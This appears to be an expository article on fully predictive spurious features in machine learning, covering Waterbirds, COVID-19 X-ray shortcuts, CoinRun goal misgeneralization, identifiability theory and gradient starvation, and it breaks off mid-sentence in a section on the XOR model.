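# Spurious features that predict the label perfectly in training: why models ignore the true feature and debiasing methods fail

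## What is a fully predictive spurious feature?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. The examples often contain more than one clue to the label, and some of these clues have nothing to do with the task. Researchers call them spurious features. They predict the label in the training data but may stop doing so where people later use the classifier. The true feature is the property that the label should track. The problem is hardest when a spurious feature is fully predictive, meaning that it matches the label on every training example.

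Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate this with cows and camels. Suppose somebody collects photographs of the two animals to train a classifier, and every cow happens to stand on grass and every camel on sand. Two animals and two backgrounds make four combinations, and the collection covers only two of them:

| | Grass background | Sand background |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | training images, label "cow" | |
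| **Camel** | | training images, label "camel" |

The animal is the true feature here and the background is the spurious one. A classifier that responds only to the animal and one that responds only to the background both label every training image correctly. They give different labels to a cow in the desert, so one labelled photograph of such a cow would be enough to choose between them, but the training set has none because that combination is one of the empty cells.

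The animal is the "true" feature because the collector wants to classify animals, not because of anything in the images. Someone who wanted to sort landscapes could train on the same photographs with the same split, and the animal would then be the spurious feature.

The source distribution supplies the labelled training data, and the target distribution is the one on which people will use the model. In the example, the source distribution contains two kinds of image and the target distribution may contain all four. Each combination of label and spurious feature is a group. In an aligned example, the true and spurious features point to the same label (a cow on grass), while in a counterexample the spurious feature points to the wrong label (a cow on sand). The counterexample share, λ, is the fraction of training examples that are counterexamples. The correlation is partial when λ is small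 but above zero, and complete when λ = 0.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction f(xᵢ) departs from the label yᵢ. An average can look excellent while a rare group does terribly, so researchers also compute accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy. The background classifier scores 100% on the cow and camel training set. On a target set with all four combinations its worst-group accuracy is zero.

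### Partial and complete correlation

Most research on spurious features studies ones that predict the label imperfectly, and the best-known test case is an image dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on an ocean or lake background and 95% of the landbirds are on a forest background. The remaining 5% of each are counterexamples, placed on the opposite background. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of images in each group. The third column below shows the training set after the counterexamples are deleted.

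| Group | Training images | Training images without counterexamples | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 4,555 | 5,794 |

The standard training set has 240 counterexamples, so λ is 5.0%. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly and exactly half of the test images. ERM can lower its loss further by fixing the 240 training errors, which a network can do either by learning to recognise the birds or by memorising those 240 pictures.

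Sagawa and colleagues found what looks like a mixture of the two. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3% (they weight the average by the group sizes in training, which raises it), but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Later results are much better. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% for group DRO, a method that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss and therefore needs some examples in every group.

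Deleting the 240 images takes λ from 5% to zero, which sounds like a minor edit. It removes every image on which the background rule and the bird rule disagree. The background rule now has no training errors left for ERM to fix, and two of the four groups over which anyone would want to compute a worst-group accuracy no longer exist in the training data. (Several research teams have tested debiasing methods on datasets stripped in this way.)

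The Waterbirds validation set, the held-out images that researchers use to choose settings, is balanced like the test set, and 599 of its 1,199 images are counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a typical application would split the validation set off from the training data at random. Under complete correlation, a random split would contain no counterexamples either. Someone who deletes the 240 counterexamples from the training set but still tunes on the standard validation set therefore has access to information that would be missing in such an application.

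Researchers still use Waterbirds despite its age and some wrong labels; *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on both the original and a corrected version. They also still assume that the spurious feature is only partly correlated with the label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) say that spurious correlations dominate most of the training samples and are absent from a minority, and their method selects informative samples of both kinds.

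### Chest X-rays and a video game

Spurious correlations can also arise unintentionally, outside artificial benchmarks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; peer-reviewed version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that the positive images in the datasets they examined came from one source and the negative images from another.

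They rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The positives came from a repository of 408 radiographs gathered from journal figures and websites. The negatives came from 112,120 radiographs taken at a single American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health.

Each repository contributed images with only one label, so the source was completely confounded with the diagnosis, and any systematic difference between the two repositories lined up with the label. DeGrave and colleagues call this "near *worst-case* confounding". The network sees only the image, so it has to rely on traces of the source, and a single trace can have exceptions. Arrows and similar annotations occurred only in the positive repository, so an arrow showed that an image was positive, but a positive image could lack one. The letters that mark the left or right side of the body differed in style between the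 two sources, and patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the frame in the positive images. A network that combines several such traces can probably identify the source almost every time, even if no single trace is perfect.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop. The gap remained when they used simpler models, and when they counted an outside image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. This lowered the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, a far larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. The networks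 had probably learned some real pathology as well, since their attention sometimes fell on the lungs, but the team attributes only a minority of the performance to it.

A second dataset, which the team had expected to be cleaner, took its positives and negatives from the same region of Spain. Models trained on it did no better on outside images. The two labels still came from different repositories, one covering a single hospital and the other several, so the source again matched the label completely.

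The other case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. CoinRun is a simple platform game designed to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left and is rewarded only for touching the coin at the far right (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same reward on every training level, however many levels the game generates. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

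*CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Agents can reach the coin without seeking it, because coins often lie on the path to the right. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) independently replicates the main result and also reports a remedy. Agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

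In a maze game from the same study by Langosco and colleagues, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This would be a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training levels fit either goal.

### How common is complete correlation?

One can grant all of this and still doubt that it matters much in practice. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, a paper that first circulated as *Towards Real-world Debiasing*, argue that the standard benchmarks exaggerate the problem and that real data are biased in a milder and patchier way. They measure two things. The magnitude of a bias belongs to one value a of the spurious feature s (a water background, say), and it captures how far the mix of labels y among examples with that value departs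 from the mix in the whole dataset:

magnitude(a) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / P(y | s = a) ], summed over the labels y.

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples whose spurious value has a magnitude above some threshold. For the Waterbirds training counts, the formula gives about 0.43 for land and 0.96 for water, using natural logarithms. Both exceed 0.1, the threshold in the comparison that follows. Every image has one of these backgrounds, so the prevalence is 1.

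Kuang and colleagues find a prevalence of 1 for the existing benchmarks. It is 0.08 for COCO, a large collection of internet images in which men appear with skateboards more often than women do, and 0.15 for COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores known for its bias against African Americans. Most examples in these two datasets have no strongly biased value. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) notes that methods optimised for complete correlation underperform when the correlation is weaker.

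Kuang and colleagues prove that when the label and the spurious feature have two values each, high prevalence requires the spurious feature to be about as common as the label it accompanies. They also prove that if both are rare, the bias of the common value approaches zero. They conclude that high prevalence should be unusual, since real attributes seldom match in frequency or split evenly.

This seems right for data that is labeled after it is collected, but not for data collected separately for each label. In the X-ray dataset, the spurious feature is the source, which is exactly as common as the label because the collectors went to one place for each label. The rarity of positives doesn't make the correlation milder either, because the second proof fixes the strength of the correlation at some level short of complete and then lets the attributes become rare. If the correlation is complete,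 P(y | s = a) is zero for some label, and the magnitude is infinite for both sources however imbalanced the dataset is. Some ordinary datasets are also exceptions to the mild pattern. In an appendix, Kuang and colleagues show that heavy makeup and gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are correlated much as bird and background are in Waterbirds.

So the way people collect data matters more here than how often attributes occur together in the world. Later work on X-rays fits this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a test of whether image sharpness or contrast alone could separate COVID-19 positives from negatives. They could in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test covers only the shortcuts it looks for, so a dataset that passes may still contain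 others. DeGrave and colleagues add that researchers have combined sources in a similar way for CT scans and other imaging tasks.

The evidence on both sides of the argument comes from a handful of datasets, which researchers picked because they already suspected a bias, so it can't show how often complete correlation occurs. The X-ray case does show that a dataset with more than 100,000 images can have the problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why no clinically viable X-ray models had emerged a year into the pandemic, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help. If each label comes from a single source, more images from the same sources would still contain no counterexample.

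## Why can the training data not identify the true feature?

In the cow and camel example, a rule that uses only the animal gives each training photograph the same label as a rule that uses only the background, so the two rules have the same loss on every example.

They therefore have the same average loss, and reweighting the examples can't separate them either. A weighted loss has the form

Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

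and if ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) is the same for both rules at every i, the two sums are equal whatever the weights wᵢ. In the standard Waterbirds training set, by contrast, somebody could put all the weight on the 240 counterexamples and raise the background rule's error from 5% to 100%. With λ = 0 there is nothing to put the weight on. A validation set from the same source can't separate the rules either, however large it is, because the same two cells of the table would be empty.

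There are in fact more than two candidates. A rule has to label four kinds of image and the training set settles two of them, which leaves four ways to fill in the rest:

| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Training accuracy | Average accuracy over the four kinds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label by the animal | cow | camel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Label by the background | camel | cow | 100% | 50% | 0% |
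| "Cow" only for a cow on grass | camel | camel | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| "Camel" only for a camel on sand | cow | cow | 100% | 75% | 0% |

One labelled photograph of a cow on sand eliminates the second and third rules. Eliminating the fourth takes a camel on grass. (A real network works on pixels and has far more than four rules open to it.)

Two networks that predict the same labels from different features can have different losses partway through training, because the loss also depends on how confident each network is. But a network that classifies images by their background can be exactly as confident as one that classifies them by the animal. Any gap in loss comes from how easily the network learns each feature, and the labels contain no evidence about which feature is the right one.

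### Rules with low source risk

Lee and colleagues make the argument precise with what they call the ε-optimal set,

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

Here F is the set of rules the model can represent, and L(f) is the risk of f, its expected loss on the source distribution. The average loss would approach this risk with unlimited data, so a small sample doesn't cause the problem.

If the loss counts wrong labels, the risk is the error rate, and two rules in the set can give different labels on at most a fraction 2ε of source inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. Under a partial correlation, a smaller ε can exclude the spurious rule. On a source with the same mix as the standard Waterbirds training set, the background rule has a risk of 5%, so it is in the set at ε = 0.06 but not at ε = 0.04. Under complete correlation, its risk is zero, so it stays in the set even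 at ε = 0, the strictest possible standard. Lee and colleagues conclude that source data alone give insufficient reason to prefer one member of the set over another, so their method also uses unlabelled target data.

The true rule can even fit the training data worse than the spurious one. In the X-ray datasets, the source of an image matched the diagnosis completely, but an infected patient's lungs may look normal on a radiograph. A rule that used only the lungs would make some errors in training, while a rule that identified the source would make none. At ε = 0, the set would contain the spurious rule but not the true one.

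In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues distinguish between these two situations. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. The cow and camel photographs are an example, since the animal rule is as accurate as the alternative but nothing in the pipeline favors it. In what they call a structural failure, the most accurate predictor in the training domain has to use the spurious feature. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the image doesn't show, in which case the ink carried extra information about the label.

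D'Amour and colleagues trace failures from underspecification to a lack of positivity, a condition from causal inference. Positivity holds when every relevant combination of values has some chance of occurring in the data. The cow and camel table violates this condition because two of its cells are empty.

### The comparison with collinear regression

Statisticians know a version of this problem as perfect collinearity. Suppose an analyst fits

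y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

to data in which x₁ = x₂ in every row. The right-hand side equals (β₁ + β₂)x₁, so the data determine the sum of the coefficients and nothing else. If the sum is 1, then (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (7, −6) all fit equally well. Adding c to β₁ and subtracting it from β₂ changes no fitted value, but it changes the prediction for a new row by c(x₁ − x₂).

In the cow and camel example, let x₁ be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let x₂ be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The weights (1, 0) then classify by animal and (0, 1) by background, while (½, ½) outputs zero for a cow on sand.

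D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of 4 gives a growth rate of 0.25, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 10. In their simulation, two pairs of values fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

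They also tested near-collinearity, using genetic variants that tend to occur together. They built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each using different representatives from the same clusters of correlated variants. The models performed about equally well on British participants in a medical database. Their performance varied far more on the other participants, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. Near-collinearity is a milder problem than perfect collinearity, because enough data can separate variants unless they always occur together.

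This problem is harder to notice in image classification than in regression. A regression analyst has a column for each variable and can see when two of them are identical. Image data has no separate columns for the animal and the background, so the problem may go unnoticed until the model is given a picture of a cow on a beach.

### What a guarantee would require

A method always needs some assumption about the target distribution, because whatever rule it returns, we can imagine a target where every label is the opposite of what the rule predicts. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and therefore assume that the true features determine the label in the same way everywhere. In their model, a linear boundary in the true features sets the label, noise flips it with a fixed probability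 q below ½, and the input is an invertible linear mixture of true and spurious features.

Their results depend on support, the set of values that occur with positive probability. Suppose the true features are bounded in training, with a gap between the two classes. If the target may contain true-feature values from outside the training support, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the minimum error q, because a second boundary through the gap fits the training data equally well but labels some of the new values differently. If every combination of true and spurious values in the target already occurred in training, ERM succeeds even when it relies on the spurious feature. It fails if the true features stay within their training support but the spurious ones don't.

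The cow and camel photographs fall between the last two cases. Both animals and both backgrounds occur in training, so each feature separately has overlapping support, but the pair (cow, sand) is new. The theorem doesn't cover this case exactly, but the table of four rules does, because all four rules fit the training data and three of them fail outside it.

Another approach is to use variation within the training data. Suppose the examples come from several environments, meaning batches collected under different conditions, such as at different hospitals. A feature whose relation to the label stays the same across environments is a better candidate for the true feature than one whose relation changes. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that identifying the true feature this way is impossible in general if nobody recorded which environment each example came from.

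One example uses coloured images of handwritten digits, split into two equally large environments. In the first version, shape is the true feature and matches the label 75% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second version, colour is the true feature and matches the label 85% of the time, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. When the environments are pooled, both versions have the same distribution: shape matches the label in 75% of examples, colour in 85%, and both at once in 63.75%. No algorithm can therefore tell from the pooled data which feature is the true one.

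The general proof swaps the roles of the features. For every process in which the true feature produces the label, there is a second process that draws the spurious feature first, then the label from its distribution given the spurious feature, and finally the true feature from its distribution given the other two. Both processes generate data with the same distribution, but in the second the spurious feature produces the label.

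Lin and colleagues also trained models on both versions of the digits and tested them where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy, shape is true | Test accuracy, colour is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers environments from an ordinarily trained model | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which looks for features with a stable relation to the label | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

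ERM and EIIL each do well on one version and terribly on the other. Someone who tested EIIL only on the first version, a standard benchmark, might think it had solved the problem.

These digits contain counterexamples, so the true feature can be impossible to identify even when the correlation is only partial. But under partial correlation, a modest assumption can be enough to identify it. If the true feature always determines the label, as the bird more or less does in Waterbirds, then 240 counterexamples rule out the background as the true feature. Under complete correlation there are no counterexamples, so this assumption can't rule out either feature.

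Knowing the environments doesn't help either. Lin and colleagues show that their method needs every spurious feature to satisfy

H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ) ≥ C > 0

for some division ρ of the data into environments, where H(Y | X_s) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the spurious feature X_s is known. If the spurious feature matches every label, this uncertainty is already zero and no division can reduce it. One could sort the photographs by camera, country or year, and grass would still mean "cow" in every pile.

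Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach a similar conclusion for data with normally distributed features. They define a quantity γ that measures how much the average spurious feature, at a given value of the true feature, differs between environments. When γ is zero, the true features can be unidentifiable even with unlimited data. When the environments do differ, in enough directions, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/γ², so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones. A set of environments in which cows always stand on grass and camels always on sand has a γ of zero. (Their theorem doesn't strictly apply to features with only two values, but the reason is the same.)

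### Why a learner can still succeed

A learner can still return the animal rule. The results show only that no learner can be guaranteed to find the true feature regardless of which feature it is. A learner whose built-in preferences happen to favour animals over backgrounds will classify every cow on a beach correctly. A person who saw the same photographs would probably do so too, because she already knew what "cow" meant.

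Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) study one such preference in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They start from a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Their machine learning version is a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs all have a red pixel in the top-left corner. These photographs also fit a rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel is another colour.

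Their answer is to prefer sparse rules, which depend on as few features as possible. The swapping rule uses two features, while the ordinary one uses only the animal. They prove that with enough training examples, any sufficiently sparse rule that fits them will, with high probability, also have low error on the target distribution. This holds if the training and target distributions match on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use, even if they differ arbitrarily on everything else.

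Sparsity excludes the red pixel because a pixel that never changes can't predict the label by itself. In the cows and camels example, it eliminates the last two of the four rules in the table, which depend on both features, but leaves the animal rule and the background rule, which depend on one feature each. The guarantee doesn't cover the background rule because it applies only if the target contains the same combinations of animal and background as the training set.

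The information bottleneck, the preference that Ahuja and colleagues propose, leads to a similar tie. Among the representations of the input that predict well, it favours the one with the lowest entropy (roughly, the least information). In their two-feature example, the true feature alone and the spurious feature alone both have an entropy of log 2, and the bottleneck favours the true one because only it predicts without error. If the spurious feature becomes perfectly correlated with the label, it also predicts without error, and the bottleneck no longer favours either feature.

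A stronger preference for one kind of feature could break the tie between features that predict the label equally well, but which feature the model should prefer depends on what the designers want. Goodman made a related point about simplicity, arguing that "green" would seem contrived to people who had grown up with "grue" as a basic word. D'Amour and colleagues note that requirements differ even within language processing, since question answering needs knowledge of the world, while translation may need to keep the meaning of the text separate from that knowledge.

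The same is true of text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative review does. The filter set aside 4,279 counterexamples for testing. The intended task is to recognise positive reviews, but the same reviews and labels would also suit the task of finding reviews that mention the ambiance.

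## Why does training settle on the spurious feature?

If two rules fit the training labels equally well, the training procedure determines which one the model learns. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from small or zero weights and repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This process tends to produce a model that relies on the features it can learn fastest.

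### Two features in a linear model

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, (3y, y), where the label y is +1 or −1. The first number is the spurious feature, with a scale of 3, and the second is the true feature, with a scale of 1. Both match the label on every training example. A linear model computes the score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts the sign of the score. The margin m is the score times the label. It is positive when the prediction is correct and large when the model is confident, and on every training example it equals 3w₁ + w₂. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

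Δ(w₁, w₂) = η σ(−m) (3, 1).

Here η is the learning rate and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), so σ(−m) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Every step points in the direction (3, 1), so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 3 to 1 however long training lasts.

With weights (3c, c), the margin on a training example is 9c + c = 10c. If the spurious feature flips, the input becomes (−3y, y) and the margin becomes −9c + c = −8c, so the model gets every such input wrong. The model still uses the true feature, which has a positive weight and pushes towards the right label each time, but the spurious feature pushes nine times as hard the other way. Scale counts twice because the larger feature gets a larger weight, which the model then multiplies by a larger input. For a spurious feature of scale s, the flipped margin is proportional to 1 − s², so the two features cancel at s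 = 1 and the model classifies flipped inputs correctly when s is below 1.

The weights (0, 1), which use only the true feature, would have classified both the training examples and the flipped ones correctly. But reaching a margin of 1 with the true feature alone requires a weight of 1, while (0.3, 0.1) is the shortest vector that reaches that margin on the training examples, at about a third of the length.

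### Gradient starvation

The factor σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. When c reaches 0.5, the weight on the true feature is 0.5, the margin is 5, and the factor is about 0.0067. A model that had only the true feature would, at the same weight, have a margin of 0.5 and a factor of 0.38, which is 56 times as large, so it would still be learning quickly. With the spurious feature present, the model already fits the training examples so well that hardly any error remains to learn from.

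Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, study this effect in neural networks. Their equations follow the strength of the network's response to each feature, and they contain a term that couples the responses, so that learning one feature affects the learning of the others. To weaken the coupling they propose spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores:

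Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + (κ/2) Σ f(xᵢ)²,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages the network from becoming very confident, and Pezeshki and colleagues argue that it should make the learning of different features more balanced.

A penalty on the score wouldn't help in the linear example. It depends on the weights only through the score, so its gradient also points along (3, 1) and the ratio of the weights stays the same. This is true of any loss that depends only on the scores of the training examples. In a nonlinear network, however, such a penalty can change how fast the features develop relative to one another.

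In the linear model, the weights on the spurious and true features slow down together. Gradient starvation is worse when the true feature takes longer to learn, because the network can use the spurious feature to fit nearly all the examples before it has learned much of the true one.

### Simplicity bias in image networks

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) with images that join a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. In one version, the digits are zeros and ones, the photographs show cars and trucks, and each digit is always paired with the same kind of vehicle. Both halves predict the label, so a network could use either or both.

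To find out which half of the image a trained network used, they randomised one half of each test image at a time, which breaks the link between that half and the label but leaves the other half intact. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

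Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on three versions of the dataset of paired digits and photographs, each with a different pair of classes. The AUC was 1.0 on ordinary test images and stayed at 1.0 after they randomised the photographs. When they randomised the digits instead, the networks could no longer rank the images, whereas a classifier that used both halves would have kept some ability to do so. They conclude that all four networks relied exclusively on the digits.

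This is more extreme than the linear example. If we randomise the spurious feature there, positive examples score 10c or −8c and negative examples score 8c or −10c, each with equal probability. The positive example scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75, even though accuracy is only 50%. A feature with too little weight to change the predicted label can still affect the ranking, so AUC is a better test than accuracy of whether a network ignores a feature altogether.

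Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that early demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. The paper gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer and establishes that they have the bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that such networks base their predictions on low-dimensional projections of the data, meaning that they use only a few of the directions in which the inputs vary.

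Vasudeva and colleagues also describe an apparent conflict with an earlier experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues (2019). There, networks began with predictions close to those of the best linear rule and later improved by using more complex features. The networks in the digit and photograph experiment never started using more complex features, probably because the digits already fitted the labels perfectly and left no errors to correct.

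The gap in difficulty between the digits and the photographs is unusually large, because a zero is much easier to tell from a one than a car is from a truck. The experiment shows how strong the bias can be, but the gap between a bird and its background may be smaller.

### The XOR model

These experiments show what networks end up using but don't explain every step on the way there. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, work out the whole course of training for a small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is positive when the first two numbers differ and negative when they match. This rule is known as exclusive or, or XOR. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals the label in aligned examples and has the opposite sign in counterexamples:

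| x₁ | x₂ | Label y | x₃ in an aligned example | x₃ in a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The true feature is the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and it always matches the label. Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label by itself, and no linear rule can compute XOR, while the spurious feature can be read from a single number. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random noise.

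The network has two layers and p neurons, and computes

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x).

Each neuron has a list of input weights wⱼ and one output weight aⱼ. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers at once by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and they draw a fresh batch at every step. They then split each neuron's input weights into parts, including one for XOR and one for the spurious feature, and follow their growth. Training goes through three phases, where θ is the size of a neuron's initial weights:

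| Phase | Length in steps, up to a constant factor | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | (1/η) √(log d / d) | Each neuron's spurious weight takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | (1/η) log log d | The spurious weights grow geometrically until they decide almost every prediction |
| II | (1/η) (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) | The spurious weights grow more slowly and the XOR weights barely grow |

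The first phase is short because the initial spurious weights are tiny. If a neuron's spurious weight has the wrong sign, training pushes it through zero within a few steps. After that, the size of the spurious weight grows at each step by roughly

η (|w_sp| + θ),

while the size of the XOR part grows by at most about

η ‖w_xor‖ + ηθ (log d)^C / √d,

where C is a constant. In both expressions the first term means that growth is proportional to current size, as with compound interest. The second term is the push a feature gets from the data however little of it the neuron has learned. For the XOR part this push is smaller by a factor of about √d, leaving logarithms aside. The difference arises because x₃ is correlated with the label by itself, so a neuron gets a strong push towards it from the start. A neuron benefits from x₁ and x₂ only when it combines them correctly, and at random initial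 weights the pushes from different examples nearly cancel.

So far, the spurious feature only has a head start and does not slow the learning of XOR. In Phase II it does. The network's predictions now depend on x₃, so the margin is about +γ on an aligned example and −γ on a counterexample, where γ is an average of the squared spurious weights. The growth of the XOR part is now at most about

η e^(−γ) w_sp² ‖w_xor‖

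plus a small additional term. The factor e^(−γ) comes from the aligned examples, which the network already classifies confidently. This is gradient starvation again, and it becomes more severe as γ increases.

The main theorem bounds the network's accuracy at the end of Phase II. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on aligned examples and at most d^(−C) on counterexamples. As the number of dimensions, d, grows, the first accuracy tends to 1 and the second to 0. The network does much worse than guessing on counterexamples because it almost always predicts the label that x₃ indicates, which is wrong for those examples.

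One might suspect that the network just needed more data. But Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that a network of this kind can learn XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, if there is no spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the spurious feature still dominates at about that number. (They have one version for moderately small initial weights, which matches the earlier result up to a very slowly growing factor, and another for much smaller initial weights, which needs larger batches.)

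The theorem assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so the counterexample share must shrink towards zero as d grows. It also assumes that λ is positive, which formally excludes complete correlation. But the argument doesn't seem to depend on counterexamples. The limit on λ ensures that the spurious weights keep growing throughout Phase II, and removing the last counterexamples can only make that easier. The theorem very probably extends to λ = 0, but LaBonte and Muthukumar don't state that case.

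### How counterexamples stop the spurious weight

In Phase II, the spurious weight changes at each step by approximately

η w_sp [ (1 − λ)(1 − σ(γ)) − λσ(γ) ].

The first term in the brackets comes from aligned examples, which make up a share 1 − λ of the data. They push the weight up, but less as the network becomes more confident about them. The second term comes from counterexamples, which push the weight down more strongly as the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

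The two terms balance when σ(γ) = 1 − λ, which gives a margin of

γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ).

γ* is the log odds that the spurious feature predicts the label correctly. At λ = 0.1 it does so nine times out of ten, so γ* is log 9, or about 2.2. Higher confidence would be unjustified for a network that used only x₃.

When λ = 0, the second term disappears and the bracket is positive at every margin. The spurious weight grows more slowly as the loss falls, but it never stops growing or shrinks. Training on more examples doesn't change this, because each one pushes the weight in the same direction.

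A few counterexamples can have a large effect in the long run. Suppose we add some inputs of the form (−3y, y) to the linear example. When a linear rule can separate the data, gradient descent with the logistic loss eventually approaches the direction with the largest margin, by a standard result. Even very rare counterexamples change that direction from (3, 1) to (0, 1), which uses only the true feature.

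How long this takes is another question. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate it for XOR in a lemma about one idealised neuron. They start the spurious weight at the balance point, √γ*, with a small XOR weight. Aligned examples and counterexamples pull the spurious weight in opposite directions, so it stays where it is. They both pull the XOR weight upwards, however, because XOR gives the right label for both. Each kind contributes λ(1 − λ) to its growth, which is therefore exponential at a rate of

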